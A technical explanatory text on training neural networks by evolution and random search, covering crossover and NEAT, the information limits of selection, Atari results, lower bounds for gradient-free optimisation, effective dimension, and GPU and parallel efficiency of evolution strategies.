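Suppose a network has two inputs and two hidden ReLU neurons, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. One neuron, P, computes the first input minus the second. The other, Q, computes the second minus the first. The output neuron adds P and Q. When each input is 0 or 1, the network returns 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they match.

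The order of the hidden neurons makes no difference to the output, but it changes the list of weights. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons, P with incoming weights (1, −1) and Q with incoming weights (−1, 1). One parent may list P first and the other Q first. Crossover might then take the first neuron from the first parent and the second neuron from the second parent, which gives the child two copies of P and no Q.

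| Inputs | Parent with P first | Parent with Q first | Child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both parents are always correct, but the child is wrong whenever the inputs differ. Averaging the parents also fails, because all the hidden weights become zero and the network always returns 0. An evolution strategy with one central network avoids the problem because all its offspring are slightly changed copies of that network, so their neurons stay in the same order.

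A layer of n hidden neurons has n! equivalent orders, so the sonar network, with layers of 7 and 10, has about 18 billion. Montana and Davis tried to correct for differences in order by showing both parents the same inputs and lining up the neurons that responded alike before crossover. This made little difference to their results. They had expected it to help most early in a run, before the members of the population start to look alike. Once a population descends from one ancestor, its members share that ancestor's neuron order, but crossover also has less variation to combine.

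### NEAT

In *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (2002), Stanley and Miikkulainen proposed lining up connections by their ancestry. Their method, NEAT, evolves a network's connections as well as its weights. Every network starts with its inputs wired directly to its outputs and no hidden neurons. A mutation can add a connection or split an existing one by putting a new neuron in the middle. The connection into the new neuron gets a weight of 1 and the connection out of it gets the old weight, so the network's behaviour changes only slightly at first.

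Each new connection receives the next number from a counter shared by the whole population, and its descendants keep that number. If the same mutation happens twice in one generation, both copies get the same number. During crossover, the program matches connections with equal numbers and takes each at random from either parent. Connections that only one parent has come from the fitter parent. In the two-neuron example, if P's connections were numbered 5 to 7 and Q's 8 to 10 in both parents, the child would get one P and one Q, whatever the order of the list. Because the numbers record descent, the same useful neuron will have differently numbered connections if two lineages evolve it separately in different generations.

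Adding nodes or connections to a network usually lowers its score until its weights have had time to adjust. NEAT therefore sorts networks into species according to how many connections they share and how similar their weights are. Networks compete mainly within their own species, and each member's score is divided by the size of the species, which stops one species from taking over.

Stanley and Miikkulainen tested NEAT on a simulated cart carrying two hinged poles, one a metre long and the other 10 centimetres. The network had to keep both upright for 100,000 time steps, or about 30 minutes, by pushing the cart back and forth. In a harder version, the network did not receive the speeds of the cart and poles, so it had to work them out from its memory of earlier inputs.

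| Method | Networks tested, speeds given | Networks tested, speeds hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier genetic algorithm with a fixed design | 80,000 | |
| Cellular Encoding, which also evolves the design | | 840,000 |
| ESP, which evolves a separate population for each hidden neuron | 3,800 | 169,466 |
| NEAT | 3,600 | 33,184 |

The difference between NEAT and ESP on the easier version was not statistically significant. To find out which parts of NEAT mattered, Stanley and Miikkulainen removed them one at a time and repeated the easier task. Without crossover, NEAT took 5,557 tests instead of 3,600. Without growth, starting from ten hidden neurons, it failed in 80% of runs and took 30,239 tests in the others. NEAT's solutions to this task had at most four hidden neurons. Much of its advantage came from having few weights to search, and it would lose that advantage on a task that needs millions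 of weights.

### What a choice can teach

Choosing one survivor from a population of P networks supplies at most log2(P) bits of information. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives a biological example in which two parents have 16 offspring, only two survive to breed, and selection supplies 3 bits. A population of 1,000 networks supplies about 10 bits per generation, and doubling it adds only one more. Large populations therefore waste computation, since two networks give one bit for two tests and a thousand give about 10 bits for a thousand tests. However, a cluster that tests all thousand at once gets those 10 bits in the time of a single test.

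This limit is strict for a genetic algorithm without crossover. Suppose the task is to memorise a random label from 0 to 9 for each of 60,000 images. The labels contain about 199,000 bits. If the program fixes its random numbers in advance, the final network depends only on which of about 1,000 children it descends from in each generation, and each such choice supplies about 10 bits. Memorising the labels therefore takes at least 20,000 generations, or 20 million tests on the full set of images. Keeping 20 survivors instead of one doesn't help, because each network still has only one line of ancestors.

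Crossover, which mixes parents' genes and is called recombination in biology, can increase the information a population gains per generation. The physicist David MacKay analysed this effect in the textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003), using a model in which each of G genes is either right or wrong and fitness is the number of right ones. In this model, a population gains up to about 1 bit per generation with mutation alone, but can gain on the order of √G bits with recombination.

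Random genomes with 10,000 genes have about 5,000 correct genes each, with a standard deviation of 50. Keeping the better half of the population raises the average by about 40. Without recombination, a population of 1,000 descends almost entirely from one founder after about ten rounds of selection, and further gains have to wait for new mutations. Recombination shuffles genes from different parents, which restores most of the spread in the number of correct genes, so the next round of selection can raise the average by nearly as much again.

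Halving the population can add 40 right genes, more than log2(P), because that limit applies to a single line of descent and recombination pools the results of many separate choices. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a general ceiling for whole populations. The information that selection builds up in one generation is at most the population size times the strength of selection, measured in bits. Keeping the better half has a strength of 1 bit, so the ceiling for 1,000 individuals is 1,000 bits, or 2,000 if selection chooses two parents for each child. Populations get close to this ceiling only when selection is weak. If one individual takes over the whole population in a single generation, the gain falls to log2 of the population size, as in the one-survivor argument. Hledík and colleagues also note that very strong selection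 in genetic algorithms gives a quick gain but reduces the long-term one, because it uses up the population's diversity.

MacKay's faster rate probably doesn't carry over to neural networks, because in his model a gene is right or wrong regardless of the others. In the two-neuron example, both of the child's neurons came from perfect parents, but each was useful only alongside its original partner.

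A gradient cannot contain more information about the task than the mini-batch used to calculate it, because the computer already has the weights. Comparing the gradient's raw size, which is 128 million bits for four million 32-bit weights, with selection's 10 bits per generation therefore exaggerates the gradient's advantage. The labels of 128 handwritten digits contain about 425 bits. Backpropagation can in principle use all of them with the compute of three forward passes, or about 140 bits per pass. Selection among a thousand networks scored on the same images supplies 10 bits for a thousand passes, or 0.01 bits per pass. Backpropagation's ceiling is still about 14,000 times higher, though a calculation from the gradient's raw size would give a ratio of several billion.

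Even this fairer figure compares upper limits, and learning can fall far short of either. How much a bit helps also depends on the task. If one random network in a thousand can already do the task, 10 bits are enough to pick one out, however many weights the network has.

### Four million weights on Atari

*Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan et al., 2017) tested how far a very simple genetic algorithm could go by training networks with over four million weights to play 13 Atari games from screen pixels. Each generation had 1,000 networks. The best 20 became parents, and each child was a copy of one parent with noise of standard deviation 0.002 added to every weight. To reduce the role of luck, the program ran the top ten networks for 30 extra episodes each, then copied the best one unchanged into the next generation. The algorithm omitted crossover for simplicity, so the order of the hidden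 neurons never mattered.

Storing and sending a thousand networks of this size is slow. Such and colleagues instead stored each network as a list of seeds, short numbers from which a random number generator always produces the same sequence. The first seed gives the starting weights and each later one gives the noise for one mutation, so any machine can rebuild the network by repeating the mutations in order. After 500 generations, a network takes 500 seeds of 28 bits, or about 1,750 bytes, while storing four million weights at 4 bytes each takes 16 million bytes. The list grows with the number of generations, not the size of the network. This method compressed the final Atari networks by factors of 8,000 to 50,000. It works only for networks evolved by a genetic algorithm, since a list of seeds cannot describe arbitrary weights.

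The seed list also illustrates the information argument. Each seed only has to identify one of the children its parent could have had, so 10 bits would be enough here, and 500 generations of selection put at most about 5,000 bits into the network. Everything else in its four million weights came from the random number generator.

Such and colleagues compared their results with published scores for an evolution strategy, for DQN, which learns to predict the future reward of each action, and for A3C, a policy gradient method. They also ran random search, which generates random networks and keeps the best one, using as many game frames as the genetic algorithm. The table shows six of the games. Higher scores are better, including on Skiing, where all the scores are negative.

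| Game | Random search | Genetic algorithm | Evolution strategy | DQN | A3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 1,164 | 4,536 | 370 | 797 | 191 |
| Skiing | −7,679 | −6,502 | −15,443 | −13,062 | −10,911 |
| Venture | 488 | 969 | 760 | 163 | 23 |
| Zaxxon | 2,538 | 6,180 | 6,380 | 5,363 | 24,622 |
| Asterix | 1,197 | 1,850 | 1,440 | 4,359 | 22,140 |
| Seaquest | 503 | 798 | 1,390 | 5,861 | 2,355 |

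Across the 13 games, the genetic algorithm beat each of the three other methods on six. It used 250 million forward passes, while DQN used 450 million forward passes and 400 million backward passes. However, the genetic algorithm used more data, with a billion game frames compared with DQN's 200 million. It took about four hours on one powerful desktop computer, while DQN took seven to ten days.

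The scores are only roughly comparable. A3C was scored from starting positions taken from human play, while the other methods used different ones. The DQN was the original version, which later variants had already improved on. Such and colleagues also chose the genetic algorithm's settings using six of the games, and they call their comparisons preliminary.

Random search beat DQN on three of the 13 games, the evolution strategy on three and A3C on six. In Frostbite, the player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo and then goes inside. One random network built the igloo in 17 moves and entered it, then built and entered another on the next level. Its median score over 200 different starts was 3,170, while DQN's average was 797.

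A billion frames is enough to test very roughly 50,000 to 400,000 networks, so picking the best one supplies fewer than 20 bits of information. If that beats DQN, which adjusts four million weights over several days, good policies must be fairly common among random networks of this design, and DQN must be failing on a fairly easy task. Such and colleagues similarly conclude that many Atari games may be easier than the scores of leading methods suggest. Possible reasons they give for the failures include noisy gradient estimates and poor exploration. A network with fixed weights behaves consistently for a whole episode, which can make it easier to find long sequences of useful actions.

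This makes the wins on Frostbite, Skiing and Venture weak evidence that selection can tune millions of weights. Better evidence is that the genetic algorithm beat random search on all 13 games, significantly on nine, and that its scores rose on every game when it ran six times longer. But on games where random search did badly, the genetic algorithm often stayed far behind, as on Seaquest, where six billion frames brought it to 850, about a seventh of DQN's score.

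The genetic algorithm and the evolution strategy behaved differently in a maze test. A robot had to navigate a maze seen from above, and its reward depended on how close it finished to the goal. The evolution strategy got stuck near a narrow corridor in eight of ten runs, probably because many of its perturbed copies crashed into the walls and lowered the average reward. The genetic algorithm needed only one child to get through the corridor, but it then ended up in a dead end closer to the goal, where the reward encouraged it to stay.

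The genetic algorithm was much slower at learning to walk, however. On the simulated humanoid from Lehman and colleagues' robustness test, it took about 1,500 generations to reach a score of 6,000, while the evolution strategy took about 100. Such and colleagues could not explain the gap. One plausible factor is that small changes to a walker's weights tend to change the distance it covers only slightly, so even poor offspring help show which way to adjust the weights, and the genetic algorithm discards them.

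## Why the cost of random search grows with the number of weights

Weight perturbation, evolution strategies and genetic algorithms all learn by running a network and scoring the result. The usual argument against training large networks this way has five steps:

1. Computing a full gradient takes about as much work as a few forward passes, however many weights the network has.
2. One loss measurement gives information about only one direction in the space of weights.
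3. The work that random search needs for a given amount of progress therefore grows with the number of weights, d.
4. Useful networks have very many weights.
5. Their losses are differentiable, so the gradient is available.

The cost of computing a gradient has been proved mathematically. In *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, Nesterov (2011) wrote that this result seemed to have "destroyed the last arguments" for optimising without derivatives, and that such methods then almost disappeared from practice for several decades. The size of useful networks is known from observation, and today's language models have hundreds of millions to billions of weights. The pretraining objective is differentiable, but the objectives of many tasks with rewards are not. Most of the dispute is about whether measuring one direction at a time makes the cost grow with d, the number of weights.

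### What a loss measurement can reveal

In the three-weight network, the mirrored test along the direction (1, 1, −1) gave a slope of 5. The true gradient is (−2, −1, −8), but gradients of (5, 0, 0) or (0, 0, −5) would have given the same slope. Each test along a linearly independent direction removes one unknown, so it takes d tests to determine d slopes.

Testing many random directions and keeping the best one helps very little. Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) prove in *HYPER-ES* that as the number of weights d grows, even the best-aligned member of a realistic population is almost at right angles to the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The best cosine similarity with that direction among G random directions is roughly √(2 ln G / d). For a billion weights and a million random directions, that is about 0.00017, only seven times better than the average single direction.

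*Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (Kerger, 2026) proves that, for one class of problems, even a clever algorithm cannot extract much more than one slope from the many digits of a loss value. The theorem covers convex functions (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) that may have kinks. The algorithm may use exact loss values, unlimited memory and unlimited computing time between tests, but no random choices. In the worst case, any such algorithm needs at least about d²/log d loss values to get within a distance proportional to 1/√d of the minimum value, while a method that receives gradients needs about d of them.

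The hard cases in the proof show where the factor of d comes from. Each is the maximum of d/2 tilted planes, and each plane has its own d/2 hidden slopes. With d = 1,000, that makes 250,000 slopes. A gradient gives all 500 slopes of whichever plane is highest at the tested point. A loss value determines roughly one slope, or only narrows the range of several. After too few tests, two functions remain that match every result so far but have minima so far apart that no single point is good for both.

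A method that Protasov published in 1996 needs only slightly more than d² loss values, so the lower bound is nearly exact. Kerger credits the AI model GPT 5.6 Sol Pro with solving the problem, and its proof of the lower bound has been verified with the proof checker Lean.

### How many tests a given amount of progress takes

Nesterov analysed the simplest random method, which measures the slope along one random direction and steps along it. On a smooth convex loss, it needs at most about d times as many steps as gradient descent. As with the round bowl, the noise in the estimate requires a learning rate about d times smaller. The same factor of d appears in Nesterov's guarantee for smooth non-convex losses, which are closer to those of neural networks, though there the aim is only to reach a point with a small gradient. The 2017 journal version, written with Vladimir Spokoiny and also called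 *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions*, has the same result.

Nesterov also ran both methods on a quadratic function that theorists use as a hard case for gradient descent. To reach the highest accuracy in the comparison, gradient descent took 7,654 steps and random search took about 31,055 × d, or roughly 4d times as many. Nesterov attributes the extra factor of four to a cautious learning rate.

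*Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) showed that, in general, no better method can avoid this factor of d. The result applies to a convex loss averaged over random examples, where the algorithm measures the loss at two points on the same example, as a mirrored pair does on one mini-batch. After T steps, the error is proportional to √(d/T), compared with 1/√T when the algorithm uses the gradient on each example. No algorithm restricted to such pairs of losses can improve on √(d/T) by more than a constant factor.

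Because the error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of steps, making up for a factor of √d in the error takes d times as many steps. With 10,000 weights, the error after a given number of steps is 100 times larger, so removing that factor takes 10,000 times as many steps.

To prove the limit, Duchi and colleagues used a linear loss whose slope along each weight is either slightly positive or slightly negative. Each example adds random noise to the slopes. Finding the lowest point in the allowed region requires knowing the sign of every slope. The gradient on one example gives a noisy measurement of each of the d slopes, while a pair of loss values gives only two weighted sums of those measurements.

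The algorithm needs even more steps if it can measure only one loss on each example, because the difference between two losses then includes the difference between the examples. With d weights, the error after T steps is at least proportional to d/√T, so the number of steps needed to reach a given error grows at least in proportion to d².

Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, studied the case where every measurement contains fresh noise, as in reinforcement learning, where two episodes can differ by luck alone. They assumed a smooth loss that curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction, which is the easiest kind for gradient methods. With noisy gradients, the error after T steps falls as 1/T, so halving it takes twice as many steps. With noisy loss values, the error after T tests cannot fall faster than √(d/T), where d is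 the number of weights, so halving it takes at least four times as many tests. They also built an algorithm that learns only which of two points has the lower loss, and its error falls with T at the same rate. This shows that a method can ignore the size of the differences, as a genetic algorithm does, without slowing how the error falls with T, although their algorithm's guaranteed error grows faster with d.

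| Setting | Error after T steps with gradients | Error after T steps with loss values | Extra steps for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth convex loss, no noise (Nesterov) | 1/T | at most d/T | up to about d times |
| Convex loss, two measurements per example (Duchi and colleagues) | 1/√T | √(d/T) | d times |
| Convex loss, one measurement per example (Duchi and colleagues) | 1/√T | at least d/√T | at least d² times |
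| Strongly curved loss, fresh noise in each measurement (Jamieson and colleagues) | 1/T | at least √(d/T) | grows as the target error shrinks |

The table leaves out constants, and Jamieson and colleagues warn against directly comparing their setting with one where two measurements share the same noise.

These results count steps or measurements, so they don't by themselves show which method takes less computation. According to Duchi and colleagues, the two approaches would be equally efficient if computing each entry of the gradient took as much work as one loss measurement. With m random directions per example, the error of their gradient-free method is proportional to √((1 + d/m)/T), which matches the rate of an exact gradient when m = d. Gradient descent takes less computation because backpropagation computes all d entries with about as much work as three forward passes.

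The limits are also worst-case limits for a broad class of losses. Every weight matters equally in the tilted plane, but a neural network's loss may be much easier to search.

### A test on handwritten digits

In Zhang and colleagues' digit experiment, an evolution strategy trained a network of more than three million weights. With 10,000 offspring per update, its gradient estimate had a correlation of only 3.9% with the exact gradient, which in a network that large is nearly the same as cosine similarity. That was enough to learn the task, but not to match gradient descent.

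Zhang and colleagues wanted to know how many offspring evolution strategies would need to close the gap, but running them with very large populations took too much computation. They used the exact gradient with added noise as a stand-in, which let them simulate 40,000 updates, 20 times for each setting. They then added offspring to a real evolution strategy 1,000 at a time until its estimate reached a 20% correlation with the exact gradient, which took about 274,000 offspring.

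| Method | Correlation with the exact gradient | Accuracy after 40,000 updates | Forward passes per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 100% | 99.11% | about 3 |
| Simulated evolution strategy | 20% | 98.99% | 274,000 |
| Simulated evolution strategy | 4% | 98.39% | about 10,000 |

At a correlation of 20%, the simulated runs nearly matched gradient descent. A real run at that correlation would take about 11 billion forward passes, while gradient descent takes the equivalent of 120,000.

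The formula √(n/(n + d)) matches the measured 3.9% if the 10,000 offspring formed 5,000 mirrored pairs. If the 274,000 offspring formed 137,000 pairs, the formula gives 20%. If all the perturbations had been independent, it would give 5.5% and 28%. Zhang and colleagues do not mention pairs, but it is fairly safe to infer them, because they were studying the method of Salimans and colleagues, who always tested perturbations in pairs. Unpaired raw scores would also have added an error proportional to the loss, so the correlation should have changed as the loss fell during training, but it stayed almost constant.

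Ma and colleagues' measurements matched the formula for a single direction both on a whole language model and when they trained only about 790,000 added parameters.

For a billion weights, 10,000 offspring would give a correlation of 0.22% with the gradient. Reaching 3.9% would take about 3 million offspring per update, and reaching 20% would take about 84 million. At a tenth of a second per forward pass, an update with 84 million offspring would take one machine 97 days. A forward pass through a dense network also takes more operations as the number of weights grows. Going from 3.3 million weights to a billion would therefore multiply the operations per update by about 300 for backpropagation, and by about 90,000 for an evolution strategy that kept its correlation at 3.9%.

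This assumes that the larger network would need the same correlation. Zhang and colleagues caution that findings on the digits may not apply to other problems, even those of similar size.

### Effective dimension

Salimans and colleagues object that the number of weights is the wrong thing to count. Suppose a linear model predicts a quantity from a list of features, and an engineer enters every feature twice. The model now has twice as many weights, but only the sum of the two copies' weights affects the prediction, so the problem is no harder. An evolution strategy behaves exactly as before if the engineer halves the learning rate and the variance of the noise. (Salimans and colleagues write that one should halve the standard deviation. Independent noise on two copies adds up to √2 times the noise on one, so dividing by √2 restores the original.)

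The calculation for the round bowl can be extended to cover this case. Suppose the loss is a bowl that curves by different amounts along d perpendicular directions. Call the curvatures h1, h2 and so on, the largest of them H, and their sum S. A step with learning rate η along an estimate G changes the loss, on average, by

−η|g|² + ½η² × (sum over all directions of curvature × average of the squared entry of G)

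For one random direction with bell-curve noise, the squared entry of G in direction i averages |g|² + 2gi², where gi is the gradient's own entry. Almost all of it comes from |g|², which is the same in every direction. Multiplying by the curvatures and adding up gives S|g|² plus a remainder of at most 2H|g|². The average change is therefore no worse than

−η|g|² + ½η²(S + 2H)|g|²

The learning rate that gives the best guarantee is 1/(S + 2H), and the loss then falls by at least |g|²/(2(S + 2H)) per step. For gradient descent, the same reasoning gives a learning rate of 1/H and a fall of at least |g|²/(2H). Random search is therefore slower by a factor of S/H + 2.

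On a round bowl, all the curvatures equal H, so S = dH and the factor is d + 2, as before. In general, the penalty depends on the sum of the curvatures, and S/H acts as the effective dimension. Entering every feature twice doubles both S and H, because moving the weights of two copies together has twice the effect and moving them in opposite directions has none. The ratio therefore stays the same, consistent with Salimans and colleagues' example.

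Suppose a network has a million weights and its loss has a curvature of 1 along 100 directions. How much random search slows down depends on the curvature along the other 999,900 directions.

| Curvature in the other directions | Sum of curvatures | Slowdown relative to gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,099 | about 10,100 |
| 0.0001 | 200 | about 200 |
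| 0 | 100 | about 100 |

Random search works without identifying the 100 directions that matter, because its large errors in the other directions are harmless where the loss is flat. A low effective dimension therefore reduces the damage from a poor estimate but does not improve the cosine similarity, which depends only on d.

This helps random search only if the remaining directions are very flat. S/H equals d times the ratio of the average curvature to the largest. If the network in the example grew to a billion weights and the extra directions also had a curvature of 0.0001, the slowdown would rise from 200 to about 100,000. To keep the slowdown from growing with the network, the average curvature has to fall, relative to the largest, as fast as d rises.

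The slowdown is also measured against plain gradient descent, which is slow in flat directions. Where the curvature is 0.0001, gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 closes only 0.01% of the remaining distance per step, so it needs 10,000 steps to shrink the distance by a factor of e (about 2.7), while random search needs about 2 million. A gradient method that rescaled every direction by its curvature would reach the bottom in one step, but random search with the same rescaling would be searching a round bowl and would still need about a million steps. Rescaling makes gradient descent 10,000 times faster and random search only about twice as fast, so the advantage of a low effective dimension mostly disappears against a better gradient method.

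Random search also takes longer steps. In the example with a slowdown of 200, a typical step is about five times as long as a gradient descent step, and almost all of it lies in directions that have little effect on the loss. This is harmless on a perfect quadratic, but a neural network's curvature changes from place to place, so a direction that is flat at one point may not be flat after many such steps.

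Having few useful weights is also different from having a small sum of curvatures. Duchi and colleagues considered problems that limit the sum of the absolute sizes of the weights, which favours solutions with few non-zero weights. Gradient methods suited to this limit are almost insensitive to d. Random search still has an error about √d times larger, up to logarithmic factors, and they prove that no method using pairs of loss values can avoid this.

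Experiments on small networks indicate that d overstates the difficulty, even when training starts from random weights. For example, Inoue's weight perturbation run on handwritten digits took far less computation than the round bowl implies. Salimans and colleagues trained a smaller and a larger network on Atari games, and the larger one did slightly better on average. They suggest that large networks have fewer poor local minima, which also helps gradient descent.

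Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they trained a digit network with only 28,938 weights, for which 5,000 mirrored pairs should give a correlation of about 38%. The network reached about 98.7% accuracy but had not passed 99% after 20,000 updates, and did so only when they raised the population to 50,000. The network with 113 times as many weights reached 98.99% in simulation at a correlation of only 20%. The comparison is loose because the two runs differed in other ways, including how they sampled the images, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the number of weights alone sets the difficulty.

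An engineer can also reduce d directly by searching only a few chosen directions. When Ma and colleagues confined the search to the 790,000 added parameters, the expected cosine similarity rose from about 0.00004 to 0.0009. Gu and colleagues searched over only 960 numbers, which set how strongly to apply each of ten candidate updates in each part of a language model. They obtained the updates by gradient descent, running seven steps of GRPO on each of ten sets of training problems. Backpropagation had therefore already found directions worth mixing, and random search only had to choose the mixture. A small effective dimension may also explain why populations of about 30 are enough to fine-tune some pretrained models.

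### Noise in the data

Gradient descent also only approximates the gradient of the full loss, since each step uses a mini-batch. To measure how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues computed the exact gradients on two random batches of 50 images. The correlation between the two averaged only 39%.

If the errors of the two batches are independent, the 39% is the share of each batch gradient's squared length that comes from the gradient over all the images. Each batch gradient then has a correlation of √0.39, or about 62%, with that full gradient, an angle of about 51°. Gradient descent reached 98.69% accuracy with directions this far off, so there is no reason to require a near-perfect estimate from random search.

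Low accuracy is enough because errors differ from one update to the next and partly cancel. If the full gradient kept the same direction for a while, the useful part of the summed updates would grow in proportion to the number of updates, and the random part only with the square root of that number. The table shows how many updates it would take for the two parts to become equally long on the network with 3,274,634 weights.

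| Method | Correlation with the batch gradient | Correlation with the full gradient | Updates until the parts are equal | Forward passes in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 100% | 62% | 1.6 | about 5 |
| Evolution strategy, 274,000 offspring | 20% | 12.5% | 63 | 17 million |
| Evolution strategy, 10,000 offspring | 3.9% | 2.4% | 1,700 | 17 million |

Noise in the data makes very inaccurate updates usable, but it does not reduce the total number of passes. Both populations need 17 million, because the smaller one has to average over more updates. The gap with backpropagation stays in the millions because both methods face data noise, and in random search the noise from random directions multiplies it.

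The gap in actual training is smaller than this, because the calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, and Zhang and colleagues found signs that they are not. In the run with 10,000 offspring, the squared length of the noise from random directions was about 1,000 times that of the noise from the mini-batch. Yet accuracy rose and fell with the sequence of mini-batches during training, which is why the run with simulated noise could reproduce those changes. One explanation is that batch noise falls mainly in directions that affect the loss, while most of the random noise falls where the loss is nearly flat.

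Random search can also reduce the batch noise without extra computation by scoring each offspring on its own random sample of images. With 10,000 offspring, this raised accuracy after 2,000 updates from 96.99% to 97.44% and made the learning curve smoother than gradient descent's. The run still took 20 million forward passes on batches of 50 images, while gradient descent reached 98.69% with the equivalent of about 6,000 such passes.

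## What parallel hardware can and cannot do for each method

Thousands of machines can share the millions of forward passes that random search needs, because no offspring depends on the result of another in the same generation. The machines also have very little to send one another. Salimans and colleagues promoted evolution strategies largely on these grounds. But each GPU, the type of processor that trains most neural networks, has to move a huge amount of data between its memory and its arithmetic units, which is why Sarkar and colleagues call the ordinary method prohibitively expensive on GPUs.

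### Between machines

Gradient descent usually runs on several machines through data parallelism, where each machine holds a copy of the weights and computes the gradient on its own part of the batch. The machines then average their gradients so that every copy makes the same update. If a network has a billion weights, a gradient of 4-byte numbers takes up 4 gigabytes. Sending it over a 10-gigabyte-per-second link takes 0.4 seconds, and the machines have to exchange gradients at every update.

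In an evolution strategy, workers can exchange scores instead, because they can rebuild one another's noise from seeds, as Such and colleagues did with their Atari networks. One update in the scheme of Salimans and colleagues goes as follows.

1. All workers start with the same weights and know one another's seeds.
2. Each worker generates its own noise, adds it to the weights and runs the test.
3. Each worker sends its score, a single number, to all the others.
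4. Each worker rebuilds every noise pattern, multiplies it by its score, and makes the same update as everyone else.

With 10,000 offspring and 4-byte scores, a worker receives 40 kilobytes per update, whether the network has a thousand weights or a billion. Sarkar and colleagues compress this further by reducing the result of each mirrored pair to +1, 0 or −1 and packing five results into one byte, so the scores of a million offspring fit into about 100 kilobytes.

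The messages are small because each test provides little information. For a billion-weight network, an estimate that has a 20% correlation with the gradient takes about 42 million mirrored pairs of tests. Sending one 4-byte difference per pair takes about 170 megabytes. A 71% correlation takes a billion pairs, or 4 gigabytes, as much data as the exact gradient.

Salimans and colleagues measured the speed-up on the simulated humanoid. Learning to walk took about 11 hours on one machine with 18 processor cores and 10 minutes on 80 machines with 1,440 cores in total. Training was therefore about 66 times faster with 80 times as many cores, which is close to the ideal. The machines were ordinary ones rented from Amazon, and they needed no special network because they only communicated after whole episodes. Waiting was a bigger concern than communication, because some episodes run much longer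 than others. Capping episodes at twice the average length guarantees that the processors are busy at least half the time.

### Combining the perturbations

The fourth step limits this scheme because every worker rebuilds every noise pattern. The work of combining the patterns therefore grows with both the population and the number of weights, and adding workers does not reduce it. Salimans and colleagues saved time by giving each worker a large block of ready-made random numbers, from which it read each pattern starting at a random position. Combining then took only a small part of the total time, but they expected it to matter with very large networks or many more workers.

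Zhang and colleagues ran into the problem with their digit network of 3,274,634 weights. One central machine combined the noise of 10,000 offspring, about 33 billion numbers, which took roughly 90 seconds per update. At that speed, combining alone would take about 50 hours over 2,000 updates.

They then divided the weights into groups of up to 5,000 and perturbed only one randomly chosen group in each offspring. Combining 50,000 of these offspring took 1.4 seconds. The new version matched the original method's accuracy but had to test five times as many offspring. In their setup, 500 workers running the new version finished in about half the time that 100 workers needed for the old one, so it used about 2.5 times as much worker time.

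Combining the offspring's noise into one update is a smaller problem for language models today. *DART-ES* (2026) describes an implementation that stores only seeds and scores and rebuilds the noise one layer at a time, so the extra memory is the size of a single layer. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), eight GPUs each rebuild all the directions from 32-bit seeds and update their own copy of the model. Adding one offspring's noise to the total takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, about as much arithmetic as passing a single token through a dense network. Testing an offspring takes far more arithmetic, because it answers a batch of questions at several hundred tokens each.

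### Inside one GPU

GPUs calculate much faster than they can fetch numbers from memory. According to Sarkar and colleagues, Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers but can read or write only 3.35 trillion bytes a second. To keep its arithmetic units busy, a program has to perform about 300 operations for every byte it moves. Engineers call the number of operations per byte a program's arithmetic intensity.

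A dense layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs has 67 million weights, which fill 134 megabytes as 16-bit numbers. Passing one input through the layer takes 134 million operations, about one per byte. Plain inference, which runs a network without training it, raises this ratio by passing many inputs through the layer at once, so the GPU reads the weights once and uses them for every input. A batch of 324 inputs brings this layer to 300 operations per byte.

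An ordinary evolution strategy loses this advantage because every offspring has its own weights. If each offspring processes one input, the arithmetic intensity stays below 1, however large the population is. The table applies the formulas of Sarkar and colleagues to 1,024 inputs and gives the shortest times the chip's specifications allow. The last row describes EGGROLL, which they designed to solve this problem.

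| | Data moved | Operations per byte | Time to move the data | Time for the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain inference | 168 megabytes | 819 | 0.05 milliseconds | 0.14 milliseconds |
| Ordinary evolution strategy | 137 gigabytes | 1 | 41 milliseconds | 0.14 milliseconds |
| EGGROLL | 201 megabytes | 683 | 0.06 milliseconds | 0.14 milliseconds |

One solution is to test every offspring on many inputs. The layer above needs at least 324 inputs per offspring, and a layer of width 1,024 needs about 725. According to Sarkar and colleagues, earlier work on language models did this, with around a hundred perturbations per update and hundreds of answers for each. This keeps the GPU busy, but much of the computation goes into scoring the same few directions more precisely.

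EGGROLL instead restricts the noise to patterns that are easy to apply. In its simplest form, called rank one, each offspring draws a list a, with one random number per output of the layer, and a list b, with one per input. The noise on the weight from input j to output i is the product of the i-th entry of a and the j-th entry of b. If M is the layer's weight matrix, E is the resulting noise matrix and u is the input, then

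(M + σE)u = Mu + σ(b·u)a

The first layer of the eight-weight network turns the inputs u = (2, 1) into the sums 4 and 1. Suppose a is (1, −1), b is (0.5, 1) and σ is 0.1. Then b·u is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2, and the correction is 0.1 × 2 × (1, −1) = (0.2, −0.2). The perturbed sums are 4.2 and 0.8. Building the perturbed matrix first gives the same two sums, with weights of 1.05 and 2.1 for neuron A and 0.95 and −1.1 for neuron B.

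The whole population can therefore share the multiplication by M. Each offspring adds a short calculation, which increases the arithmetic by 0.03% in a layer of width 8,192. Each offspring needs 16,384 random numbers for that layer instead of 67 million. The update also runs efficiently on a GPU, since summing the score-weighted patterns is a single matrix multiplication.

Each noise pattern is restricted because all its rows are multiples of the same list b. The update adds up many different patterns, so once the population is at least as large as the layer's width, the sum can change the matrix in any direction.

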